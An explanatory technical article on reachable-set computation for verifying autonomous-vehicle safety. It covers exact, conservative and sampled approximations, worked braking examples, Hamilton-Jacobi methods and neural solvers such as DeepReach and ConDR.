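# Exact, conservative and sampled reachable sets in the safety verification of autonomous vehicles

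## What is a reachable set, and when is an approximation conservative?

Reachability analysis computes every state that a changing system could get into. It belongs to control theory and to formal verification, which tries to prove that a machine behaves as it should instead of testing it case by case. An engineer specifies a mathematical model of the system, the states it might start in and the influences that might act on it, and an algorithm computes all the states that could follow. Althoff, Frehse and Girard (2021), in *Set Propagation Techniques for Reachability Analysis*, trace the approach to research on digital systems in the early 1980s. The first tools that could handle nontrivial continuous motion came out in the early 2000s.

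Reachable sets can be used to check the plans of autonomous vehicles. A self-driving car plans its path a few seconds ahead without knowing what other drivers will do. If the model is right, the plan is safe when no place the car might occupy under it overlaps a place another road user could occupy at the same moment. Althoff and colleagues note that industry mostly relies on simulation and testing, which find faults but never cover all possible scenarios.

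### States, trajectories and reachable sets

The state of a system is the list of quantities that describe it at one moment. For a car that stays in its lane, position and speed are often enough, and the state dimension n is then 2. An input is an influence that a driver or controller chooses, such as the pressure on a pedal. A disturbance is an influence that the controller does not choose, such as a gust of wind, a slope or a sensor error. The same influence can be an input for one car and a disturbance for another. When engineers verify the plan of one car, called the ego vehicle, they treat pressure on the brake pedal of the car in front as a disturbance.

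Engineers describe disturbances by a set of allowed values, without assigning probabilities to them. The tutorial *Algorithmic Verification of Continuous and Hybrid Systems* (2014) treats this as a defining feature of the method. The analysis therefore gives equal weight to a driver who brakes hard for no reason and one who coasts.

Once the starting state, the input and the disturbance are fixed, the model yields one trajectory, which is the state at every moment from then on. The forward reachable set at time t collects the states that all such trajectories have got to by then:

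R(t) = { x(t) : x(0) ∈ X₀, and u(s) ∈ U, w(s) ∈ W for every s from 0 to t }

Here x is the state, X₀ is the set of possible starting states, and U and W are the sets of allowed values for the input u and the disturbance w. Simulations can't cover every possible trajectory, because there are uncountably many and each simulation produces only one. A reachability algorithm instead moves the whole set of states forward one time step at a time.

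The reachable tube is the union of the sets R(t) over all times from 0 to the horizon T, the latest time the analysis covers. Collision checks usually need the tube. Suppose a car ahead of the ego vehicle is driving at 20 m/s (72 km/h) and can accelerate or brake at up to 8 m/s². After one second it is 16 to 24 m further on, and after two seconds 24 to 56 m. A crosswalk 20 m ahead of the car's starting point lies outside the reachable set at two seconds, because the car has passed it by then even under the hardest braking. The crosswalk lies inside the tube, so a check of only the final moment would miss a possible collision with a pedestrian there.

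A backward reachable set contains the states that can lead into a given target set. *Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability* (Bansal, Chen and colleagues, 2017) gives the example of two aircraft that must stay five miles apart. The target set contains the states where they are already too close, and the backward set contains those from which a collision could follow despite the best possible control. The calculation is a game in which the control steers away from the target and the disturbance steers towards it. Backward sets also have a tube version. For failures, *Forward Trajectory Steering for Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability Analysis* (2026) defines it as the states from which, whatever the control does, some worst-case disturbance will make the system fail within the horizon.

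A car travelling at 20 m/s that can brake at 8 m/s² needs 20²/(2 × 8) = 25 m to stop. If the car cannot swerve and the time horizon is long enough, every state at that speed with a stationary obstacle less than 25 m ahead belongs to the backward tube. *A Hamilton-Jacobi-Bellman Approach to Ellipsoidal Approximations of Reachable Sets* (2024) shows that, for systems with a control input and no disturbance, the forward set is the backward set of the same system with time reversed.

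### The car ahead, worked exactly

The model of the car ahead is simple enough that its reachable set can be computed exactly. The car's position, measured from where it is now, changes at the rate of its speed, and its acceleration can take any value between −8 and 8 m/s² at any moment. Control theorists call this model a double integrator. After two seconds of full acceleration, the car is moving at 20 + 8 × 2 = 36 m/s and has travelled 20 × 2 + ½ × 8 × 2² = 56 m. After two seconds of full braking, it is moving at 4 m/s and has travelled 24 m.

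Those figures give the range of positions and the range of speeds. They do not yet tell which positions go with which speeds.

To find that out, suppose the driver spends s of the two seconds on full acceleration and the remaining 2 − s on full braking. The final speed is 4 + 16s m/s in whatever order the two come. The final position does depend on the order, since speed gained early has longer to turn into distance:

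- accelerating first, then braking: 24 + 32s − 8s² metres
- braking first, then accelerating: 24 + 8s² metres

For any given final speed, the first formula gives the furthest position the car can reach, and the second gives the least far. Acceleration adds distance in proportion to the time left after it, so accelerating earlier always moves the end position forward, until all the acceleration comes at the start. The positions in between are also reachable, because a weighted average of two allowed acceleration histories is also allowed and takes the car to the same weighted average of the two end states.

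As s runs from 0 to 2, the formulas trace two curves in the position-speed plane. The curves meet at the full-braking state (24 m, 4 m/s) and the full-acceleration state (56 m, 36 m/s). The leaf-shaped region between them is the exact reachable set. At a final speed of 20 m/s, the car's position can be anywhere from 32 to 48 m. In *The Curious Case of Integrator Reach Sets, Part I*, Haddad and Halder (2021) derive the same pair of curves for a general starting state and show that both are parabolas, each with a single switch between the extreme inputs.

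The area follows from the width. For a given s the leaf is 16s(2 − s) metres wide, and the final speed rises by 16 m/s for each unit of s, so the area is

∫₀² 16s(2 − s) × 16 ds = 256 × 4/3 ≈ 341 m²/s.

If the acceleration limit is a, the same steps give an area of (2/3)a²T³. Haddad and Halder (2019), in *The Convex Geometry of Integrator Reach Sets*, derive this formula differently. They build the set from line segments and take the limit of the area as the segments become shorter and more numerous.

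The smallest upright rectangle around the leaf is 32 m wide and 32 m/s high, with an area of 1,024 m²/s. In general, its area is 2a²T³, three times that of the leaf, for every acceleration limit a and horizon T. The excess lies towards two corners, one at 56 m and 4 m/s and the other at 24 m and 36 m/s. The car cannot reach these corners. To be 56 m along, for example, it must have accelerated fully the whole time, so its speed must be 36 m/s. For position alone, though, the rectangle is exact, because the car can reach every position from 24 to 56 m.

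Whether the box is good enough depends on the property being checked. If the ego vehicle plans to stay behind the car ahead at the two-second mark, only the position matters, and the box gives the same answer as the exact set. But suppose the plan fails if the car ahead is more than 45 m along and slower than 10 m/s, perhaps because the ego vehicle is due to merge at that point. At 10 m/s the car can be at most about 35 m along, so this failure cannot happen, but the box still contains states that count as failures.

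These numbers are simplified. Real cars brake harder than they accelerate. *Predicted-occupancy grids for vehicle safety applications based on autoencoders* (2025) uses limits of 4.5 m/s² for acceleration and 9.0 m/s² for braking over the same two-second prediction, and with those limits the car would travel 22 to 49 m. The starting state is also never known exactly. If the position may be off by 1 m and the speed by 1 m/s, the range of 24 to 56 m widens to 21 to 59 m. The example also has no speed cap. A car that cannot exceed 30 m/s gets no further than 53.75 m, so leaving out the cap adds some states that such a car cannot reach, without removing any reachable ones.

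### Outer and inner approximations

The exact reachable set can be computed only in rare special cases, according to Wetzlinger, Kochdumper and colleagues (2022) in *Fully-Automated Verification of Linear Systems Using Inner- and Outer-Approximations of Reachable Sets*. Engineers therefore usually compute one of two kinds of approximation. An outer approximation, or over-approximation, contains the whole reachable set and usually other states as well. An inner approximation, or under-approximation, contains only reachable states and usually not all of them.

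The box around the leaf is an outer approximation. We can make an inner one just as easily by assuming that the driver never accelerates or brakes harder than 5 m/s². The car is then 30 to 50 m along after two seconds. It can reach every state in this smaller set, but the set leaves out many other reachable states.

An approximation can be valid but useless, since the entire plane is an outer approximation of any set and the empty set is an inner one. Engineers often measure how good an approximation is by the Hausdorff distance, the greatest distance from any point of either set to the nearest point of the other. The distance between the leaf and its box is about 17, measured from the corner at 56 m and 4 m/s to the nearest point of the leaf, close to 45 m and 17 m/s. This figure arbitrarily treats a metre and a metre per second as equal. The distance between the two position ranges is zero.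 A tolerance stated as a Hausdorff distance therefore means little unless the engineer has specified which quantities are compared and how they are scaled.

Verification compares the computed set with an unsafe set, the set of states the system must never enter. In traffic, these are typically states where the ego vehicle would overlap another road user or leave the road.

| Computed set | It avoids the unsafe set | It touches the unsafe set |
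|---|---|---|
| Exact | Proves safety | Proves danger |
| Outer | Proves safety | Proves nothing; reading it as danger can be a false alarm |
| Inner | Proves nothing; reading it as safety can be a false "safe" | Proves danger |

A set fitted around the end points of simulated trajectories may be neither outer nor inner, and then it proves nothing in either column.

The example of the car ahead can show both errors. Suppose the ego vehicle follows at a steady 20 m/s. In two seconds it covers 40 m, while the car ahead may cover only 24 m, so the initial gap must exceed 16 m. If the gap is 12 m, the front of the ego vehicle ends up at 28 m on the scale used above. The inner set, which limits braking to 5 m/s², begins at 30 m, so there is no overlap. This is a false "safe", because a driver who brakes at the full 8 m/s² would be at 24 m, and the ego vehicle would have hit the car. Now suppose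 the gap is 18 m and the outer set allows for braking at 10 m/s², which the car ahead cannot manage. The outer set then begins at 20 m and the ego vehicle reaches 22 m, so the check fails although no collision is possible. This false alarm causes some needless braking.

A system may be safe even when an analysis based on outer sets fails to prove it. In *Reachability Analysis for Cyber-Physical Systems*, Chen and Sankaranarayanan computed outer sets for a patient's blood glucose under two versions of an automated insulin controller. The analysis proved that glucose stays below 260 mg/dl over 24 hours with one version, but could not prove this for the other, which leaves open whether the patient would ever exceed that level. They also point out that an outer set supplies no concrete counterexample. For a car, this means the engineer learns that some manoeuvre might cause a crash, but not which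 manoeuvre, or whether it exists at all.

If an inner set includes even one state that violates the safety property, it settles such a case by proving the property false. *Inner-approximate Reachability Computation via Zonotopic Boundary Analysis* (2024) describes this use. Wetzlinger and colleagues use both inner and outer sets in an algorithm for systems with linear dynamics. It computes an outer set within a known Hausdorff distance of the exact one, then shrinks it by that distance to obtain an inner set. If neither set decides the question, the algorithm reduces the permitted error and tries again. On two versions of a model of an International Space Station module, each with about 270 state variables, it proved the specification false in 10 and 191 seconds. On a traffic scenario with six other vehicles, it proved a planned car trajectory safe in 64 seconds, after two refinements.

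However, that car check could only have shown that a plan was safe. The model includes the planned trajectory among its state variables, and the plan carries no uncertainty, so the reachable set has no thickness in those directions. Shrinking such a set by any distance leaves nothing, so the inner set was bound to be empty. For an unsafe plan, the method would have kept refining forever without reaching an answer. Wetzlinger and colleagues suggest searching for a crash by simulation in such cases.

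### Which side is conservative

An approximation is conservative if its only errors are to declare danger where there is none. The literature also uses the word in a conflicting sense, as a criticism of a set so much larger than the exact one that it rules out too many good plans. According to lecture slides from Verimag, a French research laboratory, over-approximations should be conservative but also accurate, with "not too many false positives".

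For the motion of other road users, the larger set is the conservative one, though this is not true of every reachable set. The ego vehicle has to stay clear of everything other road users might do, so leaving out a possible manoeuvre can hide a crash, while including an impossible one can only cause a false alarm. Koschi and Althoff (2020), in *Set-based Prediction of Traffic Participants Considering Occlusions and Traffic Rules*, therefore predict all acceptable future behaviour of the road users that the car has detected and of those that may be hidden from its sensors. *SPOT*, the CommonRoad prediction tool they worked on, includes full acceleration, full braking and arbitrary lane changes.

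The qualification "acceptable" matters because such a set is conservative only relative to its assumptions. *SPOT* assumes that others obey the traffic rules and drops the assumption for an individual road user once it detects a violation. *Fully Automated Verification of Linear Time-Invariant Systems against Signal Temporal Logic Specifications* (2023) handles a no-passing sign similarly, by computing the space that a car could occupy and removing the part that would break the rule. The remaining set still encloses all legal behaviour, but not a driver who overtakes anyway. An engineer who relies on such a set has to defend its assumptions separately.

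The ego vehicle's deviation from its plan needs an outer set for the same reason. According to the Carnegie Mellon Robotics Institute's *Autonomous Vehicle Safety Verification* project page, a trajectory can be safe if the car follows it perfectly but unsafe under some deviations. If the controller can let the ego vehicle run up to half a metre ahead of its plan, the required gap of 16 m behind the car ahead becomes 16.5 m. A verifier that used an estimate of the tracking error without this half-metre would certify gaps that are too short.

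When the engineer instead wants to show that the ego vehicle has at least one escape manoeuvre, the dangerous mistake is to count one that does not exist. Suppose the car is travelling at 20 m/s towards an obstacle 30 m ahead. Braking at 8 m/s² stops it in 25 m, but on a wet road the tyres may deliver only 6 m/s², and stopping then takes just over 33 m. An outer approximation of the car's reachable set includes the 25 m stop, so a check based on it would report an escape even when the road is too wet for one. An inner approximation excludes that stop because it is built only on the braking that the tyres are sure to deliver. Engineers therefore use inner approximations when they need a guaranteed estimate of what a system can do, as *Online Guaranteed Reachable Set Approximation for Systems with Changed Dynamics* (2022) describes.

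In the notation of Bansal and colleagues, a safe escape requires that there exists a control such that, for all disturbances, the car avoids danger. Because the car chooses its control, leaving out some of the choices is harmless, but every disturbance has to be covered. A complete check therefore uses both inner and outer sets. The engineer picks a braking manoeuvre from an inner set of what the car can do, puts an outer set around the way the car might actually carry it out, and tests that against an outer set for everyone else on the road.

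The same reasoning applies to backward sets. When the target is a collision, the backward set contains the states to avoid, so only an outer approximation is conservative. When the target is a safe stop on the hard shoulder, the set contains the states from which the car can still reach that stop. This set needs an inner approximation, because wrongly including a state would mean treating a safe stop as possible when it is not.

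## When can the exact reachable set be computed?

The reachable set of the car ahead has a short exact formula because the car's model has only two state variables and one bounded input. For larger models, an algorithm needs a type of shape that remains the same type after each step of motion, so that it can repeat the same calculation at every step. Convex polytopes, which generalize convex polygons to any number of dimensions, have this property when the system is linear and moves in discrete time steps.

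### Polytopes and their growing descriptions

A discrete-time linear system follows the rule

x(k+1) = A x(k) + B u(k) + w(k)

where k counts the time steps and A and B are fixed matrices. Suppose the possible states at step k fill a polytope, and the allowed inputs and disturbances do too. Multiplying a polytope by a matrix gives a polytope, and so does adding every point of one polytope to every point of another. The set at step k+1 is therefore also a polytope, and the algorithm has approximated nothing. If all the numbers in the model are fractions, it can avoid rounding errors as well.

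But the polytope usually gains corners at every step. Suppose the driver ahead can choose a new acceleration only every half second. In two seconds the driver makes four choices, each between −8 and 8 m/s², and the reachable set is a polygon with eight corners. With a new choice every tenth of a second, it has 40. The number of corners grows much faster in higher dimensions. If a system has six state variables and one input and starts from a single known state, its reachable set can have 33,328 corners after 20 steps and more than 1.3 million after 40. A zonotope describes the same set by the line segments that generate it, and with one input each step adds only one segment.

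An exact set for a discrete-time model can still be too small for the real car. The eight-cornered polygon covers 320 m²/s, while the leaf-shaped set for a driver who can change acceleration at any moment covers 341 m²/s. For that driver, the polygon is only an inner approximation. It also leaves out the motion between time steps.

Exact computation extends to piecewise-linear systems, which follow different linear rules in different regions of the state space. The algorithm cuts the set along the borders between regions and moves each piece by the rule for its region. Each piece may then straddle another border and need to be cut again. If every piece splits in two at every step, there are about a million pieces after 20 steps.

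Many neural networks are piecewise linear too. A ReLU unit, the most common building block, outputs its input if the input is positive and zero otherwise, so the whole network is linear as long as the same units stay active. A network with 64 such units has up to 2⁶⁴, or about 1.8 × 10¹⁹, patterns of active units. A small set of inputs may produce only a few of these patterns, which is why exact methods can work for small networks. But Clement, Pierro and colleagues (2026) note in *Enumeration-Guided Training of Neural Hamilton-Jacobi Safety Certificates* that finding exactly which inputs lead a network to a given output is in general #P-hard, which means it is at least as hard as counting all the solutions of a logic puzzle.

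*Data-Driven Nonconvex Reachability Analysis using Exact Set Propagation* (Zhang, Niazi and colleagues, 2026) uses "exact" in a narrower sense, to describe how it multiplies a set of models by a set of states. Its method is for systems whose matrices A and B are unknown. From recorded inputs and states and a known bound on the noise, the method builds a set of matrices that contains every pair consistent with the data. It then multiplies this set by the current set of states. Ordinary zonotopes cannot represent such a product exactly, so earlier methods enclosed it in a larger set at every step, and the excess accumulated. Zhang and colleagues use a more flexible shape, the constrained polynomial zonotope, which can represent the product exactly.

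They state that "exact" refers only to these set operations and not to the true reachable set. The result covers every model in the set, but only one of them is the real system, so it is an outer approximation of what that system can do. If the noise exceeds the assumed bound, the result may miss states the system can reach. The description of the set also grows quickly. Multiplying a model set with γ terms by a state set with h terms gives γ + h + γh terms. If both start with ten terms, the next state set has 120 and the one after it has 1,330, not counting the terms added by inputs and noise.

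### What undecidability rules out

A question is decidable if some algorithm always finishes with the correct yes-or-no answer. It is decidable whether a discrete-time linear system with polytopic sets can enter an unsafe polytope within 50 steps, because an algorithm can compute all 50 reachable sets and check each one.

Continuous time is harder, even for linear systems. The car ahead has piecewise polynomial trajectories, which algorithms can handle exactly, but the trajectories of other linear systems combine exponentials with sines and cosines. One of the simplest questions about these trajectories is whether a function that satisfies a linear differential equation equals zero anywhere in a given time interval. In *On the Skolem Problem for Continuous Linear Dynamical Systems*, Chonev, Ouaknine and Worrell (2015) proved that this question is decidable for bounded intervals if Schanuel's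 conjecture, an unproved statement in number theory, is true.

*On the Decidability of Reachability in Continuous Time Linear Time-Invariant Systems* (2020) attributes the difficulty to trajectories that touch the boundary of the unsafe set without crossing it. A sufficiently precise calculation will detect a crossing, because a sign changes, but at any finite precision a touch cannot be distinguished from a near miss. A safety check can avoid this problem by computing the smallest gap with an error of less than half a millimetre and raising an alarm if the result is half a millimetre or less. Over a bounded interval, this calculation always finishes and catches every collision, including a touch. Its only drawback is that it may raise a false alarm when the true gap is less than a millimetre.

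With an unlimited horizon, discrete time has a similar open question, the Skolem Problem of whether a sequence defined by a linear recurrence ever hits zero. *Twisted Rational Zeros and Local-Global Principles for Linear Recurrence Sequences* (September 2026) lists it as solved only for recurrences in which each term depends on at most the previous four. *On quantitative aspects of ideal membership certificate and GCD inequality for polynomials* (2026) reports that Luca, Ouaknine and Worrell have proved the general problem decidable if Cramér's conjecture, about the gaps between prime numbers, holds. The problem does not arise for a planner with a horizon of a few seconds.

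Hybrid systems mix continuous motion with switching between modes, as a car does when it changes gear or its emergency braking cuts in. For some classes of hybrid systems, reachability is undecidable, meaning that no algorithm can determine in every case whether a system can reach a given state. Chen and Sankaranarayanan describe a proof by Asarin, Maler and Pnueli that this is true even when every variable changes at a constant rate within each region of the state space, if there are three or more variables. Reachability is also undecidable for nonlinear systems that never switch.

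These theorems mean that no single algorithm can answer the question for every system in the class, though a particular car model may still be easy to settle. The known decidable subclasses severely restrict switching. In initialized rectangular automata, for instance, a variable must be reset to a value in a specified range whenever a switch changes how fast it may vary. A car's speed cannot be reset this way, because it carries over from one gear to the next.

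Engineers can also accept "unknown" as a third answer. An algorithm that computes an outer approximation over a finite horizon always finishes, either with a proof of safety or with "unknown". Undecidability only guarantees that such an algorithm will return "unknown" for some systems. Chen and Sankaranarayanan add that a finite horizon is often the right choice, since many failures would show up early and a model with changing parameters may not stay valid for long.

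### Hamilton-Jacobi reachability

Hamilton-Jacobi reachability applies to general nonlinear systems, including those with a disturbance that works against the controller. It describes the backward reachable tube with a function on the state space, found by solving a partial differential equation. *Robust Verification of Controllers under State Uncertainty via Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability Analysis* (Lin, Pinto and Bansal, 2025) sets out the steps.

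The engineer defines a failure function l(x) that is zero or negative in the unsafe states and positive elsewhere. For a car approaching an obstacle, l can be the remaining gap in metres. The score of a trajectory is the lowest value of l along it, so a score of zero or less means a collision at some point. The value function V(x, t) is the score when the system runs from state x at time t until the horizon T, with the control chosen to maximize the score and the disturbance chosen to minimize it.

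The equation for V follows from looking at a very short time Δ. The lowest gap from now on is either the gap now or the lowest gap from the next moment on:

V(x, t) = min { l(x), max over u of min over w of V(x + f(x, u, w)Δ, t + Δ) }

Here f gives the rate of change of the state. For small Δ, the second term is close to V + Δ(∂V/∂t + H), where

H = max over u of min over w of ∇V · f(x, u, w)

is the Hamiltonian. It measures how fast the value changes as the state moves, when the control and the disturbance both play their best move. Subtracting V from both sides and letting Δ shrink gives the Hamilton-Jacobi-Isaacs variational inequality:

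min { ∂V/∂t + H, l(x) − V } = 0, with V(x, T) = l(x)

At the horizon, the value V is the current gap. A solver starts there and works backwards in time. The backward reachable tube consists of all states where V is zero or negative, and its boundary is the level set V = 0.

In the earlier example of braking for an obstacle, the disturbance is a wet road, which may cut the braking from 8 to as little as 6 m/s². With a gap g, a speed v and a long enough horizon, the value is V = g − v²/12. This satisfies the equation. Under full braking on the worst road, the gap changes at the rate −v and the speed at the rate −6. The slopes of V are 1 for the gap and −v/6 for the speed, so H = (1)(−v) + (−v/6)(−6) = −v + v = 0. At 20 m/s and 30 m from the obstacle, V is about −3.3, and the car may be unable to avoid a crash. If the road were certain to be dry, V would be 30 − 25 = +5.

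The result also depends on the horizon. With a two-second horizon, the car covers at most 28 m under full braking, so V is +2 and the state lies outside the tube, even though on the worst road the car would hit the obstacle about 0.3 seconds after the horizon ends.

The standard game assumes that the controller knows the true state, which a car relying on cameras does not know. Lin and colleagues therefore fix the controller and let the adversary choose both the perception error and the disturbance. If the controller is a neural network, the worst error may be too hard to find exactly. In that case, they bound the controller's possible outputs and use a lower bound on H. This lowers V and enlarges the tube, so the check stays conservative.

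### The cost of the grid

The equation rarely has a solution as simple as the one for braking, so classical solvers store V at the points of a grid covering the state space. With 100 points per dimension and 8 bytes per value, one copy of V takes 8 × 100ⁿ bytes.

| State variables | Memory for one copy of V |
|---|---|
| 3 | 8 MB |
| 4 | 0.8 GB |
| 5 | 80 GB |
| 6 | 8 TB |
| 8 | 80 PB |

*Reliable Conditioned Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability via Subsolution Learning on Exact Local Windows* (Jang and Xiao, 2026) puts the practical limit at six state variables. Two cars, each with two position coordinates, a heading and a speed, need eight. With 30 points per dimension, a six-state problem fits into about 6 GB, but the computed set is then much coarser. A three-dimensional problem takes tens to hundreds of milliseconds to solve, and the solver has to start again whenever the obstacles change.

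A change of coordinates can sometimes reduce the number of variables. In Air3D, a standard test problem in which one aircraft pursues another, the danger depends only on their relative position and heading, so the problem needs three variables instead of six.

Many papers treat grid solutions as the ground truth, but they contain numerical errors. The solver estimates slopes from neighbouring grid values, which blurs sharp edges in V and can move the boundary of the tube in either direction. In the braking example, the true boundary at 20 m/s lies at 33.3 m. If the solver puts it at 32.8 m, a car 33 m from the obstacle will be classified as safe, although on a wet road it may not be able to stop. In their tests, Jang and Xiao therefore count a state as wrongly declared safe only when the discrepancy exceeds a "grid tolerance".

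To make a numerical solution conservative, the engineer needs a bound on its error and has to know in which direction an error is dangerous. *Certified Approximation of Probabilistic Reachable Sets via Parabolic Hamilton–Jacobi–Isaacs Equations* (2026) gives such bounds for systems with random noise. It constructs one function below the true value and one above it. Apart from a small smoothing error, each differs from the true value by at most the remaining time multiplied by the residual, which is the largest amount by which the function fails to satisfy the equation. For neural solutions, the engineer still has to verify the sign of the residual.

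### Neural networks in place of the grid

DeepReach, which Bansal and Tomlin introduced in 2021, replaces the grid with a neural network that takes a state and a time and outputs an estimate of V. Training adjusts the network to make the residual small at randomly chosen points. Memory no longer grows exponentially with the number of state variables, so the method can handle far more of them than a grid can.

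Training a network does not guarantee a safe estimate of V. The residual never reaches zero, and it is checked at only finitely many points. The usual loss also penalizes positive and negative residuals equally, although overestimating V can make an unsafe state appear safe, while underestimating it can only cause a false alarm. Even a perfect fit would not be enough, because the equation has false solutions with kinks that satisfy it almost everywhere. Jang and Xiao prove that, in collision-avoidance problems without a disturbance, any such solution lies on or above the true value. Trained networks, which never fit perfectly, produce estimates both above and below it.

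In *ConDR*, Givens, Johnson and colleagues (2026) train the network to underestimate the true value. The network's estimate is the failure function l(x) minus a positive correction, so it can never exceed l(x). A one-sided loss pushes the residual below zero by a margin m. If the network solved the equation with this shift exactly, its estimate would never exceed the true value and would be below it by at most m times the remaining time. Most of the experiments used m = 0.02 and a horizon of 1, in a problem where aircraft collide at a distance of 0.25.

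ConDR was compared with DeepReach and MADR, a variant of DeepReach that is also trained on simulated worst-case trajectories. The ground truth was computed on a grid with 81 points in each of three dimensions. Air6D is the same pursuit as Air3D, expressed in six coordinates. In the collision tests, each network was used as a safety filter that took over steering when it classified a state as unsafe. The pursuer followed a learned attack strategy, and every run began in a state that was safe according to the ground truth.

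| Problem and method | Unsafe states called safe | Safe states called unsafe | Runs with a collision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Air3D, no filter | – | – | 21.5% |
| Air3D, DeepReach | 0.22% | 0.59% | 4.0% |
| Air3D, MADR | 2.66% | 0.21% | 17.2% |
| Air3D, ConDR | 0.09% | 0.71% | 0.4% |
| Air6D, no filter | – | – | 16.0% |
| Air6D, DeepReach | 1.23% | 0.32% | 9.8% |
| Air6D, MADR | 1.96% | 0.40% | 11.3% |
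| Air6D, ConDR | 0.06% | 0.65% | 7.8% |

ConDR made the fewest dangerous errors, but its rate of 7.8% is much too high to count as a guarantee. The theorem covers the exact solution of the shifted equation, which the trained network only approximates. On Air3D, ConDR's estimate was on the correct side of the true value in 96% of states.

Givens and colleagues also prove that a correction after training can restore the guarantee. If the residual is at most r everywhere, then the set of states with an estimated value of at most rT contains the true tube. However, they estimated r from 200,000 random points, so the bound covers 99% of the sampled distribution and may fail on the remaining 1%. Muenprasitivej and Aksaray (2026) report in *Contingency-Aware Planning via Certified Neural Hamilton–Jacobi Reachability* that some researchers have instead used automated theorem provers to bound the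 residual everywhere. This gives a sound outer or inner approximation but does not certify the control policy derived from the network.

An overly conservative estimate can make a safety filter worse than no filter, as one ConDR experiment showed. When the researchers removed the part of the loss that keeps the estimate close to the true value, the network classified every state as unsafe. This is a valid outer approximation, but it made the network steer all the time with no useful information about where to go. Against a simple pursuer, 34.8% of runs ended in a collision, compared with 17.8% without any filter.

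*From Global to Local* (Smith, Deglurkar and colleagues, 2026) leaves the learned controller unchanged and tests where it can be trusted. In its example, a drone race with 12 state variables, one drone must safely overtake another. Before the race, the method draws 158 pairs of nearby starting states, runs both members of each pair with the same controls and records how far apart they drift. It subtracts an allowance for this drift from the safety margin of each simulated flight and certifies the states whose margin stays positive. During the race, it tries to extend the certified region near the drone. It simulates another 158 starts in a ball around the closest point on the region's boundary and shrinks the ball until none of them fails.

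With 99.9% confidence, the chance that a randomly drawn case is certified but unsafe is at most 10%. This bound is weak for a vehicle, and it applies only to states drawn from the same distribution as the samples, which may differ from those a drone meets in flight. Outside the certified regions, a fallback controller steers the drone without any guarantee, and it was active in 38% of the control steps. The calculations took 126 milliseconds per step on average, longer than the 100 milliseconds each step lasts.

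Clement and colleagues come closest to a proof. Their neural network defines a region of states. Every state in the region must be safe, and a fixed backup controller must keep the system inside the region at the next step. Together, these conditions imply safety for all time. A mixed-integer solver, which can handle ReLU networks exactly, checks both conditions over the entire state space. This is feasible because the network has only two layers of 32 units.

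The new part of Clement and colleagues' work is how it searches for mistakes during training. Earlier methods followed the network's gradient to find individual states that violate a condition. The new method uses a collection of decision trees to find whole regions of violations, and draws training examples from them. These regions only guide the training, so an error in them cannot invalidate the final proof. For a robot arm with six state variables, the certified region grew from 49% to 70% of the truly safe states, and the average total time fell from 7,955 to 1,732 seconds. On a cart that balances a pole, the new method was four times as fast but certified slightly fewer of the safe states, 45.0% instead of 45.9%. For a model racing car with four state variables, the older method found no certificate within 150 minutes, while the new one certified 62% of the safe states in 29 minutes.

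They then used the certificate as a safety filter for the racing car. In five simulated runs with randomly placed obstacles, the normal controller crashed every time and the backup controller four times, while the filtered car never crashed. With only five runs, though, a filter that failed 45% of the time would still avoid every crash about once in 20 attempts. They also used the certificate to steer a real one-tenth-scale car around six obstacles on a track it had not driven before.

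The solver can only handle ReLU networks, so it checks a network that imitates the car's motion under the backup controller. The safety theorem assumes that the network matches that motion exactly everywhere in the certified region. Clement and colleagues suggest that a margin based on a Lipschitz constant could account for any error in the network, but they did not include one in the verification.

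## How do conservative methods enclose every trajectory?

Set propagation follows only the states that the car can reach, whereas a grid solver computes a value at every grid point, including states that the car will never get near. The algorithm encloses the possible starting states in a simple shape and moves it forward in short time steps until the horizon. Wherever a step is not exact, the algorithm enlarges the shape enough to cover the error. The result contains every trajectory of the model, but the enlargements can add up over hundreds of steps.

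### One step of a linear system

Most of these algorithms use zonotopes or shapes derived from them. A zonotope is a centre point with line segments added to it:

Z = { c + α₁g₁ + … + αₚgₚ : every αᵢ lies between −1 and 1 }

Here c is the centre, and each vector gᵢ, called a generator, is half of one segment. A rectangle has two generators. To multiply a zonotope by a matrix, the algorithm multiplies the centre and each generator. To add every point of one zonotope to every point of another, written ⊕, it adds the centres and joins the lists of generators. Both operations are exact and take little computation. Antoine Girard published a reachability algorithm based on them in 2005, and JuliaReach's *A Reachability Algorithm Using Zonotopes* works through it as an example.

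Suppose the state of a linear system changes at the rate Ax + w, where the disturbance w can take any value in W at any moment. Without a disturbance, a time step of length τ multiplies the state by the matrix exponential e^{Aτ} = I + Aτ + (Aτ)²/2 + …. With one, the set at the end of the step satisfies

R(t + τ) ⊆ e^{Aτ} R(t) ⊕ τW ⊕ E

The term τW is the direct effect of the disturbance. The set E covers the disturbance's indirect effect, which arises as the system carries the direct effect along during the step. According to Althoff and colleagues, the size of E shrinks with the square of τ.

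As an example, the car ahead starts at a position of 0 ± 1 m with a speed of 20 ± 1 m/s, and the time step is half a second. Its acceleration can again be anything from −8 to 8 m/s².

- The starting set has the centre (0, 20) and the generators (1, 0) and (0, 1).
- Half a second of motion moves the centre to (10, 20) and turns the generators into (1, 0) and (0.5, 1), because a faster car gets further.
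- The disturbance adds the generator (0, 4), since half a second at 8 m/s² changes the speed by 4 m/s.
- The set E adds the generator (1, 0), since the same acceleration also changes the position by ½ × 8 × 0.5² = 1 m.

Adding up the generators gives a position of 7.5 to 12.5 m and a speed of 15 to 25 m/s. Both ranges are exact, and so is the position range of 21 to 59 m after four such steps. But the set as a whole is too large. For example, it includes a driver who gains 4 m/s in the first half second yet falls a metre behind.

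So far the set covers only the end of each step, but a collision can happen during the step. In *Set-Based Computation of Vehicle Behaviors for the Online Verification of Autonomous Vehicles*, Althoff and Dolan take the convex hull of the sets at the start and end of the step. This hull would contain every trajectory if all trajectories were straight lines, so they enlarge it to allow for curvature and for disturbances during the step. When a car brakes at 8 m/s² for half a second, its trajectory in the position-speed plane departs by up to 25 cm from the straight line between its first and last states. Over a tenth of a second, it departs by at most 1 cm.

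If the matrix A never changes, the algorithm needs to build such an enlarged hull only for the first step. It can then move that hull forward to cover each later interval.

The last operation is simplification. Each step adds generators, so the algorithm replaces some of them, usually short ones, with a box that contains their sum. Engineers limit the number of generators by setting a maximum zonotope order, which is the number of generators per state variable. With a maximum order of 20, a model with six state variables keeps at most 120 generators.

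### Why the excess accumulates

A box drawn around a set contains extra states, and the next step moves them forward along with the real ones, so the next box has to contain them too.

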